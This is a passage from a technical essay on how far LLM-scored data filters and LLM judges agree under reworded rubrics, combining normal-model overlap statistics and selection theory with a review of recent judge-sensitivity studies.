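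The model is symmetric between high and low scores, so the table also applies to the documents that filters remove. If two filters each remove the lowest-scoring 1% and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, each filter removes 54% of the documents that the other removes. If they each remove the lowest-scoring 5%, the overlap is 64%.

The results hold even if the raw scores don't follow a bell curve, as long as some order-preserving transformation of each score would make the pair jointly normal. This is because a percentile threshold depends only on the order of the documents.

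### Why stricter filters agree less

A document usually gets an extreme score partly because of something specific to that scoring, such as a phrase in the rubric that happens to suit it. A second scoring doesn't repeat all of that luck, so the document's second score tends to be closer to the average. This is regression to the mean, and its effect is larger for more extreme scores. With r = 0.9, the kept documents look like this:

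| Keep rate | Cut-off | Average first score of kept documents | Their average second score | Average margin over the cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.75 | 1.58 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 2.40 | 0.07 |

A document's second score varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 0.44, whatever the keep rate. A margin of 0.72 keeps most documents above the cut-off despite this variation, but with a margin of 0.07, nearly half of the documents in the top 1% fall below it. With r = 0.7, the average second score of the top 1% is 1.87, well below the cut-off.

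Overlap falls partly because stricter filters share fewer documents by chance, but kappa, which corrects for chance, also falls. At r = 0.9, it is 0.71 when the filter keeps half the pool, 0.65 at 10% and 0.54 at 1%. Huynh (1978) found the same pattern for exams in *Reliability of Multiple Classifications*. Under a normal model of test scores, kappa rises with the test's reliability and falls as the pass mark moves toward either extreme.

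### A million documents

Suppose two scorer models rate a million documents with the same value rubric, their scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.87, and each filter keeps the top 10%. Turki and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.89, between two of their student classifiers.

The model needs the ordinary correlation r between the normal scores, and Spearman's coefficient is slightly lower than that. For a normal pair, the conversion is

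r = 2 sin(π × 0.87 / 6) ≈ 0.88

Putting r = 0.88 and k = 0.1 into the integral gives O = 0.66. Each filter keeps 100,000 documents, and about 66,000 of these are kept by both. The other 34,000 in each set are kept by only one filter, so the Jaccard index is 66,000/134,000, or about 0.49. Changing the scorer model would replace about a third of the kept documents, despite a rank correlation that most people would call strong.

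If the filters each kept half the pool, they would share about 421,000 of 500,000 documents. If they each kept 1%, they would share about 5,000 of 10,000.

Most of the replaced documents are near misses. Of the 34,000 that only the first filter keeps, about 23,000 rank between 100,001st and 200,000th under the second scorer. If the rubric is only a rough guide to what the developer wants, swapping one near miss for another may not matter much. The other 11,000 are more likely to matter, because the first scorer puts them in its top 10% and the second puts them outside its top 20%.

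### The same calculation in hiring and exams

Personnel psychologists have used this calculation since 1939, when Taylor and Russell published tables for judging whether a hiring test was worth using. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to software for the method, explains the three inputs. The base rate is the share of applicants who would do the job well, the selection ratio is the share the employer hires, and the validity is the correlation between test scores and job performance. The output is the success ratio, the share of those hired who do well. If half of applicants would do the job well, the employer hires the top-scoring 20%, and the validity is 0.35, then the success ratio is about 70%.

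The overlap share equals the success ratio when the base rate and the selection ratio are both k. Clearing the cut-off under the other scoring takes the place of doing the job well, and the correlation between the two scores, r, takes the place of the validity.

The Taylor–Russell version also works when the kept sets differ in size, as they often do with fixed score thresholds. If one wording keeps 8% of the pool, the other keeps 16%, and r is 0.9, the documents kept by both make up about 90% of the smaller set and about 45% of the larger. The Jaccard index is 0.43, close to the maximum of 0.5 for sets of these sizes.

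Developers can also calculate the correlation needed for a given overlap share. *TaylorRussell*, a package for the statistics language R, solves for any one of the four quantities given the other three. An overlap share of 0.9 requires a correlation of about 0.95 if the filter keeps half the pool, 0.99 if it keeps 10% and 0.996 if it keeps 1%.

Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, apply the normal model to selection with a fixed number of places, as with a percentile threshold. They compare the applicants a panel selects with those who are truly the best, and show that under the model the error rate depends only on the reliability of the ratings and the share selected. In one example, grant review at the US National Institutes of Health, about 2.8 reviewers scored each proposal and 18% of proposals got funding. They estimate that 39.7% of the funded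 proposals were not among the best 18%.

Two panels would agree with each other even less than each agrees with the truth, because both make errors. The reliability of the averaged NIH scores is about 0.59, so a panel's scores correlate at √0.59 = 0.77 with true quality but only at 0.59 with the scores of a second, equally reliable panel. By the same normal model, the two panels would share about 47% of their funded proposals, although each would fund about 60% of the best ones. Two filters with a 47% overlap could therefore each overlap considerably more with an ideal filter. Both could also be far from ideal if the ratings don't measure the right thing, which Bartoš and Martinková assume they do.

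Their comparison of several grant programmes supports the point about strictness. The estimated share of funded proposals that were not among the best ranged from 18% to 75%, mostly because the programmes funded different numbers of proposals. If all the programmes had funded the same share, the lowest and highest estimates would have differed by at most 30 percentage points instead of about 58.

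Researchers in educational testing use the term decision consistency for whether a student who passes one version of an exam would pass another. Wan, Brennan and Lee (2007), in *Estimating Classification Consistency for Complex Assessments*, trace its two usual measures to papers from the 1970s. Hambleton and Novick proposed the proportion of students who get the same result twice, and Swaminathan, Hambleton and Algina proposed using kappa to correct for chance. The uncorrected proportion is misleading for a strict filter. At r = 0.9, it rises from 86% when the filter keeps half the pool to 94% at 10% and 99% at 1%, while the overlap share falls from 0.86 to 0.54 over the same range. At 1%, nearly all the agreement is on documents that both filters discard.

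Consistency can also be calculated for a single exam candidate. Brennan and Wan (2004), in *A Bootstrap Procedure for Estimating Decision Consistency for Single-Administration Complex Assessments*, note that a candidate who passes with probability p gets the same result on two attempts with probability p² + (1 − p)². The same formula applies to a document scored twice by a noisy scorer. A document with a 95% chance of being kept gets the same decision both times about 90% of the time, while one exactly on the borderline does so half the time.

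Testing researchers have long disagreed about whether the normal model is good enough. Brennan and Wan call its central assumption "usually highly implausible" for exam scores. Three years later, Wan and colleagues compared five methods on simulated exams that mixed multiple-choice questions with essays, and the normal approximation was one of two that gave relatively accurate estimates without a correction. The other, from Livingston and Lewis's *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores* (1993), uses the reliability of the scores and data from a single exam, but fits a more flexible distribution of true scores.

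Mellenbergh and van der Linden argue in *The internal and external optimality of decisions based on tests* that consistency, which overlap measures, is the wrong way to judge a decision procedure, and that researchers should ask how good its decisions are. That question is clearly more important for a value filter, but answering it requires some agreed standard of which documents belong in the corpus, while overlap can be measured without one.

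### How much of the disagreement is noise

If the scores from two wordings have a correlation of 0.88, part of the disagreement may be scorer noise and the rest a real effect of the wording. Classical test theory separates the two. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) defines a true score as the average score someone would get over many repetitions of a test, and measurement error as the difference between that average and the score on one occasion. Researchers can estimate reliability from the correlation between two equivalent versions of the test. For a scorer model, the corresponding figure is the correlation between two runs with the same rubric, which is one form of the repeat baseline.

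Write each score as a true score plus an error, X = T + E and Y = U + F, with errors that are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. The errors then add nothing to the covariance, so Cov(X, Y) = Cov(T, U). They do increase the variances. If ρ_X is the reliability of X, meaning the share of its variance that comes from true scores, then the standard deviation of T is √ρ_X times that of X, and the same goes for U and Y. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of X and Y gives the attenuation formula:

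r_XY = r_TU √(ρ_X ρ_Y)

Noise in both scorings makes the observed correlation smaller than the correlation between true scores, r_TU. Even if a paraphrase changed nothing and r_TU were 1, the observed correlation would be only √(ρ_X ρ_Y), where ρ_X and ρ_Y are the reliabilities of the two scorings.

Suppose that two wordings have an observed correlation of 0.88, and that each has a correlation of 0.95 with itself when the scorer runs again. The correlation between their true scores is then 0.88/0.95 = 0.93. For a filter that keeps 10%, the normal model gives:

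| Comparison | Correlation | Overlap share | Documents replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same wording, run twice | 0.95 | 0.78 | 22% |
| Two wordings, without noise | 0.93 | 0.73 | 27% |
| Two wordings, as observed | 0.88 | 0.66 | 34% |

Without scorer noise, the paraphrase would replace 27% of the documents. Noise hides much of this effect, so subtracting the repeat baseline from the observed figure gives only 34 − 22 = 12%. The replaced share depends on a square root, so the squares of the percentages roughly add, rather than the percentages themselves: 0.22² + 0.27² is about 0.12, and so is 0.34².

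The correction assumes that random errors in the scores from the two wordings are independent, so it is wrong if they share those errors, for instance because both runs see the same badly extracted version of a page. Sampling error can also push the corrected correlation above 1 when the reliabilities come from small samples. Consistent mistakes don't count as noise. Lee and Harris point out that systematic bias can make a measurement less valid without making it less reliable. For example, a scorer that marks down every document written in slang would do so on every run.

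What counts as noise is also partly a choice. Lee and Harris stress that no definition of a repetition is universally correct, and that the right one depends on how people will use the scores. If a repetition means running the same rubric again, the effect of a paraphrase is a real difference. If it means using any reasonable wording of the same question, each wording is one draw from a large set, and its effect is part of the error. The second definition seems closer to what people want from a value filter, because they don't mean to select documents for their fit with a particular synonym.

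This matters most when a scorer always gives its most probable answer. Two runs then agree perfectly, so the narrower definition leaves no noise to correct for, but the scores may still change a lot after trivial changes to the scorer's instructions. A student classifier can also give a document the same score every time, so a meaningful repeat has to include new labels and a newly trained student.

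### Where the normal model can go wrong

The model uses one number that describes the whole pool to predict what happens among the top-scoring documents. If two scores are jointly normal, their Spearman and Kendall coefficients should imply the same r, with Kendall's τ converting as r = sin(πτ/2). The pair of classifiers from Turki and colleagues passes this modest check, since their Spearman correlation of 0.89 and Kendall correlation of 0.72 both convert to about 0.90. But this agreement is only weak evidence about the few documents that a strict filter keeps.

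Upper tail dependence is the value that the overlap share approaches as the keep rate goes to zero. For two jointly normal scores, it is zero whenever their correlation r is below 1. At r = 0.9, the overlap share is 0.54 for the top 1% and 0.44 for the top 0.1%, and it keeps falling toward zero as the filter gets stricter. If the scores have the same correlation but follow a joint t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often, the overlap share levels off at about 0.63.

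Value filters could agree on the top documents more or less often than the normal model predicts. They would agree more often if the best documents were unmistakable, such as a memoir about someone who repeatedly tells the truth despite serious personal consequences. They would agree less often if high scores depended on interpretation, as with the news story about the accountant and her employer's fraud, while a page of product listings was obviously irrelevant. The second case seems more likely for a rubric about honesty and fairness, though no published measurement settles the question.

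An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Take two datasets of 1,000 documents, each scored twice:

- **Dataset A.** Both scorings put the same 500 documents in the bottom half, in the same order. They also agree on which 500 belong in the top half, but order them in completely unrelated ways.
- **Dataset B.** This is dataset A turned upside down. Both scorings order the top 500 identically and disagree completely about the order of the bottom 500.

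| | Spearman correlation | Expected overlap share, top 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset A | 0.875 | 0.20 |
| Dataset B | 0.875 | 1.00 |
| Normal model | 0.875 | 0.67 |

Datasets A and B have the same Spearman correlation because reversing both rankings doesn't change the size of any difference in rank. In dataset A, the two filters rank the top 500 documents in unrelated orders and each keeps 100 of them, so they share 20 on average. In dataset B, they share all 100. Someone who saw only the Spearman correlation couldn't tell these cases apart.

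Dataset A is an extreme example of a common problem, in which many easy documents produce most of the correlation. The example rubric gives 0 to any document that describes no conduct, which would include much of the web. If both scorings give 0 to the same half of the pool and are unrelated on the other half, the Spearman correlation is still 0.86. A high correlation might therefore show only that both scorers can recognize documents that describe no conduct.

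Allred (1991), in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, made the same point about hiring tests, using invented data for 1,000 people per test. Two of the tests each had a correlation of 0.65 with job performance. On one, high scorers always performed well while low scorers varied widely. On the other, low scorers always performed poorly while high scorers varied widely. Both tests led to the same proportion of correct decisions, but the first let through almost nobody who would fail at the job and the second let through many. In another dataset, the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.39 after Allred removed the people with the lowest test scores, and to 0.28 with a higher cut-off.

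A similar test for a value filter could recompute the correlation after dropping documents that both scorings rate as irrelevant, then compare the fall with the one the normal model predicts. Some fall is expected, because correlations shrink when the range of scores does.

Bartoš and Martinková used simulations to test their version of the model when its assumptions fail. When true quality was skewed, with a long tail of exceptionally good applicants, the model usually underestimated how many of the best were selected at strict cut-offs and overestimated it at lenient ones. When 10% of applicants got reversed ratings, the model overestimated how many of the best were selected. Either problem could occur with web documents. Scores for honest conduct are probably skewed, since most pages contain little of it, and a scorer that misread satire would give some pages nearly the opposite of the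 right score.

Rounding scores to whole numbers discards information and usually lowers their correlation, so entering the lower figure in the normal model makes the overlap look too small. A scale from 0 to 5 loses less information than a scorer that returns only "keep" or "remove". If the underlying scores have a correlation of 0.9 and each filter keeps 10%, the correlation between the two lists of keep-or-remove decisions is 0.65, which equals kappa. Using 0.65 as r would predict an overlap share of 0.43, but the real share is 0.69. A tetrachoric correlation avoids this error by finding the r that would have produced the observed decisions.

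Real selections can overlap much less than the normal model predicts. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing examples for fine-tuning a language model. Both favour examples that would change the model in the same direction as a small set of target examples, but one estimates this from the whole model and the other from its last layer only. Across 20 combinations of model and task, the median Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.52. When each method chose 5,000 of 197,196 examples for one of the models, the average Jaccard index between their selections was 0.037.

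A Spearman correlation of 0.52 converts to r = 0.54. At this keep rate of about 2.5%, the normal model predicts an overlap share of 0.21 and a Jaccard index of 0.12. The observed Jaccard index corresponds to an overlap share of only 0.07, which is a third of the prediction but above the 0.025 expected by chance. Weak agreement among the top scores is one possible reason. Others are that the methods chose examples for each target in turn, instead of taking the top of one overall list, and that the two pipelines differed in other ways. In a separate experiment on choosing problems for reinforcement learning, the two selections shared 69% of their problems, so the low overlap isn't a general property of the last-layer method.

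Developers can check the normal model on their own data by measuring the overlap at several cut-offs and calculating the r that each overlap implies. Suppose two scorings share 69% of their documents at a keep rate of 10% but only 40% at 1%. These overlaps imply r = 0.90 at 10% and r = 0.82 at 1%, so agreement among the top documents is weaker than the normal model predicts from the overlap at 10%. In that case, developers should measure the overlap at the cut-off the filter will use.

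## Testing a reworded rubric

A developer can test whether wording matters by scoring the same documents under several versions of a rubric and checking whether the scores change more than when one version is run twice. Published tests use language models to judge short texts, such as summaries and chatbot answers, rather than to filter a corpus for values. In most of them, rewording changed more decisions than noise can explain. The effect ranged from nothing detectable, when a large model applied a safety policy, to about a third of all ratings, when a small model scored summaries from 1 to 5.

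### The procedure

1. Write at least four paraphrases, which makes five wordings with the original.
2. Have several people check that each paraphrase asks for the same judgement, and rewrite any that doesn't.
3. Draw one sample from the real pool and score every document under every wording. Keep the scale, the scorer model, its settings and the rest of the prompt the same.
4. Score the whole sample a second time under each wording.
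5. Apply the filter's cut-off to every set of scores. Compute the overlap share between two runs of the same wording, which is the repeat baseline, and between runs of different wordings.
6. Score the sample once more with a control rubric that ought to change the results, such as a deliberately stricter one.

With 10,000 documents and five wordings, steps 3 and 4 take 100,000 calls to the scorer model.

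Testing only one paraphrase of a rubric can hide how much the wording matters. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts for judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful and ran them all on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three of the prompts had the same structure and gave the judge the same kind of expert persona, so they differed only in surface wording. With these three prompts, the judge flagged 15.3%, 13.3% and 33.3% of the answers from one chatbot, DeepSeek V3. The first two results differ by only 2 percentage points, so comparing them alone would have suggested that wording hardly matters.

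Each wording needs its own repeat run because some wordings produce noisier scores than others. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o mini twice under each of two versions of a rubric for summaries. The model repeated its score 90.2% of the time under one version and 86.6% under the other, but its scores matched across the two versions only 65.0% of the time.

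The control rubric helps detect a scorer whose results are consistent only because the instructions have little effect on them. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the meaning of pass-or-fail criteria for answers to health questions. Their judge, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict for only 16.8% of answers from one chatbot and 32.2% from another. The ideal figure is probably below 100%, since an answer that names no drug fails both "names the right drug" and "names a wrong drug". Even so, a judge that keeps most of its verdicts when the criteria are reversed would do very well on a test of paraphrases without applying the criteria properly.

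The test also needs a rule for documents that get no score. In one experiment with reworded safety policies, Gemini 3 Flash often returned output that the software couldn't read. Rewording changed 7.6% of its verdicts beyond noise if those cases are left out, and 26.6% if they count as changes. Refusals also leave documents without scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of requests to compare passages from COVID-19 research, while Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. A value filter will process many documents about violence and abuse, and the rule for keeping or dropping those its scorer refuses could affect the results more than rewording the rubric does.

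### Checking that the paraphrases are equivalent

If a paraphrase changes the question, the test measures the new question's effect and reports it as an effect of wording. The most careful check so far comes from Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, who rewrote a safety policy for AI agents. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points:

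- the force of the obligation ("must" or "should")
- the behaviour it covers
- the exceptions
- who has to justify an action
- the default verdict when the evidence is unclear
- how serious a breach has to be

A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. About 97% passed the first time, and a model rewrote the rest until they passed.

Even this check may miss differences in meaning. In one of Weng and colleagues' examples of an equivalent rewrite, "private information" becomes "confidential data" and "verified authorization" becomes "confirmed consent". An employer can authorize the release of an employee's records without the employee's consent, so a careful judge could reach different verdicts under the two versions.

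For a value rubric, annotators would need a different list that covers at least what earns a high score (conduct, topic or the author's attitude), whose conduct counts, how to weigh good conduct against bad, and what to do with a document that shows no conduct. The invented paraphrase of the honesty rubric fails the item on weighing conduct because it replaces "outweighs" with "predominates".

A more serious slip would be to replace "Score how far the document shows people acting honestly and fairly" with "Rate how strongly honesty and fairness feature in the text". The new sentence sounds like a fair summary of the old one, but it rewards documents that discuss honesty as well as those that show it. A few probe documents, chosen because the two readings give them different scores, make the slip visible:

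| Probe document | Score for showing honesty | Score for featuring honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophy essay on whether lying is ever right | 0 | 5 |
| Company code of ethics | 0 | 5 |
| Report of a fraud trial, with a long speech by the judge on honesty | 0 or 1 | 3 or 4 |
| Story of a shopkeeper who walks miles to return a customer's change | 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Bread recipe | 0 | 0 |

The expected scores are invented, but a developer could collect a few dozen real documents of each kind and score them with each paraphrase before the main test. If the essays and codes of ethics go from 0 to 5 under one paraphrase, that paraphrase has changed the rubric's meaning.

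A scorer could also reward an essay about honesty under the original wording, which gives a 5 when honest conduct is the document's "main subject". If the probes get high scores under the original, the developer should fix the rubric before testing any paraphrases.

After the main test, it helps to read the documents that moved in or out of the kept set. If most are of one kind, the wordings probably treat that kind differently. Zhang's 12 prompts all defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Yet the share of answers flagged varied between prompts by 39.6 percentage points for requests involving copyright, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. A plausible reason is that the shared definition doesn't settle whether reproducing song lyrics, for example, is harmful, so each prompt's other words had more influence. The remedy is to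 decide the question in the rubric, because discarding the outlying paraphrase would only hide the gap in the definition.

Automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute for these checks. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each judging prompt they studied. A standard model for comparing sentences gave the wordings an average similarity of 0.93 out of 1, although they had few words in common. Yet pairs of wordings that were more similar did not produce more similar judgements (correlation −0.11, indistinguishable from zero). Nearly all the pairs had similarities between 0.92 and 0.95, so a correlation would have been hard to detect. The safer conclusion is that a similarity above 0.9 does not guarantee similar judgements. "Shows honesty" and "features honesty" would probably pass such a check easily.

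Subasic and colleagues also had three annotators rate whether each pair of prompts required the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, which they took as confirmation that the prompts were equivalent. That is a fairly good score, but some of the paraphrases may still have changed the question a little.

### How much rewording changes beyond noise

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest experiment that subtracts a repeat baseline. The experiment used 880 items from existing datasets with human labels, and 25 judge models did four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Each item came with two instructions that differed only in wording. One pair was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement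 accurate?", each followed by a request to answer yes or no.

Each judge evaluated each item four times, twice under each wording. The Judge Sensitivity Score is the share of items on which the judge gave the same answer under both wordings. The loss due to rewording is the judge's agreement with itself when the wording stayed the same, minus this score. For example, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same coherence rating 99.2% of the time when the wording was unchanged and 77.2% of the time when it changed, a loss of 22.0 percentage points.

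| Task | Items | Possible answers | Average loss | Judges in the average | Clearly above 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | 250 | 1 to 5 | 0.181 | 19 | Yes |
| Factuality | 250 | Yes or no | 0.057 | 24 | Yes |
| Preference | 130 | A or B | 0.045 | 20 | No |
| Relevance | 250 | A or B | 0.034 | 24 | No |

The last column depends on how independent the judges are. The 25 judge models come from only eight vendors, one of which supplied seven. Models from the same vendor share training data and methods, so a quirk in one is likely to appear in the others. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore calculated the uncertainty treating vendors, not models, as the independent units, which made the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times larger. All four losses were still distinguishable from zero, but only those for coherence and factuality were clearly larger than 0.02, the smallest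 loss they considered practically important. They chose that threshold after seeing the first judge's results, so it carries less weight than one fixed in advance.

A scale with more levels leaves more room for a judge's scores to vary. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the coherence ratings to two groups, 4 or 5 and 3 or below, the average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. The lower figure is a better guide to what a filter would do, because a cut-off at 4 divides scores in the same way. Much of the original loss came from ratings that moved by one point, and a move from 2 to 3 would not change which documents such a filter keeps.

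A loss of 0.074 could still mean a large change in which documents a filter keeps. If two filters each keep a share k of the pool, and a share O of the documents each one keeps are also kept by the other, they disagree on 2k(1 − O) of the pool. For a filter that keeps half the pool, extra disagreement on 7.4% of documents lowers the overlap by about seven percentage points. For a filter that keeps 10%, extra disagreement on just 1% of the pool lowers it by five points. The coherence figure doesn't measure how many decisions would change at such a strict cut-off, so it can't be used to predict the overlap there.

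Among judges with reliable baselines, the loss on coherence ranged from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models weren't consistently more stable. Among three Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the largest lost less than the smallest on factuality but slightly more on relevance, where the 14-billion-parameter model was the most stable.

### Why a noisy scorer can look insensitive to wording

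Subtracting the baseline works badly when the scorer is very noisy. Suppose that a scorer gives a document the score k with probability p_k under one wording and q_k under the other. Two independent runs of the first wording agree with probability Σp_k², two runs of the second with probability Σq_k², and one run of each with probability Σp_k q_k. Averaging the two baselines and subtracting the agreement across wordings gives

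loss = ½ Σp_k² + ½ Σq_k² − Σp_k q_k = ½ Σ(p_k − q_k)²

A noiseless scorer might always rate a borderline document 3 under one wording and 2 under the other, giving a loss of 1. A noisier scorer might rate it 3 with probability 0.6 under the first wording and 0.4 under the second, and otherwise rate it 2, giving a loss of 0.04. The same small effect of wording could produce both losses, but the second is lower because noise brings the two sets of probabilities much closer together.

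DeepSeek V4 Flash, accessed through one of its two providers in the experiment, is a real example. It gave the same coherence rating under both wordings 62.8% of the time, and matched itself 63.0% of the time when the wording stayed the same. The difference, a loss of 0.002, would make it look like one of the most stable judges, even though more than a third of its ratings changed from run to run. These runs used temperature zero, at which a model is supposed to choose its most probable output every time.

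Bellibatlu and colleagues averaged only results with a repeat baseline of at least 0.90, which excluded 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task. Including those 11 slightly lowers the average loss for coherence, to 0.158, and slightly raises the average loss for relevance, to 0.039.

The repeat baseline also depends on how the software calls the model. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated coherence through an agent program that sent it 50 items at a time, its agreement between repeat runs dropped from 0.998 to 0.684, and its apparent loss from rewording shrank from 0.206 to 0.124. A test of a value filter should use the same batching and settings as the real pipeline. It should also report the repeat baseline next to the overlap across wordings, because a small difference between them can mean either that rewording has little effect or that the scores already vary a lot between repeat runs.

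### Lessons from a withdrawn benchmark

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew their first version of JudgeSense after reviewers found faults in it. Its 75 items were written directly into the code, although they were described as coming from established benchmarks. In every comparison of two texts, the correct one came first, so a judge that always answered "A" would have looked perfectly accurate and stable.

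One of the factuality instructions also reversed the meaning of the answers. It asked whether a response contained errors, so "no" meant that the response was accurate, while under the other instructions "yes" did. A judge that answered correctly both times therefore counted as inconsistent. Including this instruction produced nearly the same rate of disagreement for every judge, which revealed the fault. Real sensitivity to wording varies between models, so a uniform rate suggests a problem with the test. A test of value rubrics with several scorer models would benefit from the same check.

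The first version also concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. All three of its judges came from one vendor, and the conclusion no longer held when the number of judges rose to 25.

Rebuilding the benchmark introduced new faults. The code assigned pairs of instructions in a fixed rotation that happened to match the alternation of true and false statements, so the instruction pair revealed the right answer. Testing every document with every wording avoids this problem and makes it possible to compare individual wordings. The final JudgeSense doesn't allow that comparison because each item appears with only one of ten possible pairs.

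No person rated whether the final instructions in each pair mean the same thing, so their equivalence remains an assumption. An automatic check confirmed only that both instructions request the same set of answers and that neither reverses the question. Bellibatlu and colleagues print all 20 instructions, and most readers would probably accept the pairs as synonymous. A value rubric is much longer, so a paraphrase of it has far more places to change the meaning.

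### Which criteria are most affected

Subasic and colleagues tested a wider range of criteria, using five models (GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B, Llama 3.3, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL), 12 datasets and five wordings of each prompt. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings. Kappa was 0.89 across five runs with the same wording. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in their main table, though they also report 0.24 in the text without explaining the difference.

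Agreement depended heavily on the criterion. Kappa was highest, at 0.69, for groundedness (whether an answer follows from the evidence supplied). It was 0.47 for factual correctness, 0.39 for whether a chatbot's reply was interesting, and 0.26 for the overall quality of a reply.

Honesty and fairness probably belong nearer the lower end, because a scorer has to interpret what people did and why. Kim and colleagues offer some support for this. When they changed how a rubric numbered its levels, judgements that a model could check against a source text were usually among the least affected. Theory of mind, which concerns what people in a text believe or intend, was one of the most affected, and deciding whether someone is lying requires much the same skill. The pattern has exceptions, such as safety, which was the second most affected ability in that dataset despite having fairly explicit criteria.

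Kappa can make the instability look worse than it would be for a filter. Fleiss' kappa counts a 7 and an 8 on a ten-point scale as a complete disagreement, and it falls if one wording is simply stricter than another. A filter with a percentile threshold isn't affected by a uniform difference in strictness. In a separate test, Subasic and colleagues ranked four chatbots by their average scores under each wording. The ranking never changed for overall quality on one set of everyday dialogues, although this kind of criterion had a kappa of only 0.28, but it changed a great deal for factual correctness on one set of questions. Low agreement on scores can therefore occur with a stable ranking, and the reverse also happens. But averages over 100 replies hide most of the changes to individual scores, so a stable ranking of chatbots doesn't mean that individual documents would keep their order.

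People given the same prompts were apparently more consistent than the models. Ten annotators scored 650 items under different wordings and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80, against 0.40 for the models. Subasic and colleagues also cite an earlier annotation project in which paraphrased guidelines lowered human agreement only from 0.81 to 0.72. However, Subasic and colleagues describe the human figures as "normalized to 0–1". Kappa normally runs from −1 to 1, so a raw value of 0.60 could have become 0.80. If they didn't rescale the models' figures in the same way, the real gap between people and models is about half the reported one.

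Subasic and colleagues' baseline kappa of 0.89 also applies only to models running at almost zero temperature. At a temperature of 0.7, kappa for an unchanged prompt fell to 0.39, roughly the same as for reworded prompts at the lower temperature. Noise might therefore hide the effect of rewording the rubric when a scorer runs at 0.7. They propose voting across several wordings, which would average out some of the noise and some of the effect of wording.

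### Reworded safety policies

The experiment by Weng and colleagues is the closest to a test of a value filter, because the judges applied a written policy with several criteria to each text and returned a verdict. The texts were records of AI agents' actions, typically about 600 tokens long. The judges decided whether each agent had acted safely under the policy, which had six rules on matters such as fraud, physical harm and sharing private data.

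| Judge model | Verdicts that changed on a repeat run | Extra changes from equivalent rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% |

Nearly all the changes in GPT-5.4 mini's judgments were noise, but without the repeat baseline it would have looked like one of the judges most sensitive to rewording. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model tested, showed no effect of rewording, but it judged 200 texts, too few to rule out an effect of one or two percentage points.

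Replacing words with synonyms had little effect on most judges, but moving an exception to the front of a rule changed between 6.4% and 9.1% of verdicts beyond noise for Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini. For example, "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization" became a statement that sharing is acceptable with authorization, followed by a statement that sharing without it is a violation. Both versions allow the same actions, but the second states the permission first. Paraphrases of a value rubric should therefore vary clause order as well as vocabulary. In the example rubric, that could mean putting the instruction to ignore the author's opinion before the description of what to score.

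Weng and colleagues had two human labels for many of the texts, one from a strict standard and one from a lenient one, and called a text clear if the labels matched. Equivalent rewrites of the rubric changed the verdicts on clear texts at nearly the same rate as on ambiguous ones. This is worse for a value filter than if they had changed only the verdicts on documents that reasonable people disagree about.

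As a control, Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. This changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe, so the verdicts clearly depended on the policy's content. Replacing the policy had several times the effect of even the most disruptive cosmetic change, which suggests that Weng and colleagues are wrong to conclude that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength". Their figures suggest that wording had a small but real influence on most of these judges.

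Their results again show that correlation is a poor measure of a filter's stability. Safety scores under the original and rewritten policies had Spearman correlations between 0.86 and 0.94, but 2.9% to 7.4% of texts still switched between pass and fail.

A judge that is stable with one rubric may not be stable with another. When Weng and colleagues switched to a second safety policy, GPT-5.4 mini went from showing the smallest effect among the four smaller judges to showing the largest. A developer who picks a scorer model from a published table of stable judges therefore can't assume it will be stable with a rubric about honesty.

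Zhang found much larger effects, but measured the total share of answers that each prompt flagged, which changes when one wording makes the judge stricter. A filter that removed flagged documents would have removed 13.3% under one wording and 33.3% under another. Even if the smaller removed set were entirely inside the larger one, their Jaccard index would be only 0.40.

Zhang didn't run the same prompt twice, so the experiment doesn't show how much results vary between identical runs. Random noise is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap, though, because random changes from harmful to harmless and back partly cancel. The lack of any human check is a bigger weakness, because some readers might take the strictest wordings as requests for a stricter standard. Those wordings described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" or told it to use detailed rubrics.

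### Renumbering the levels

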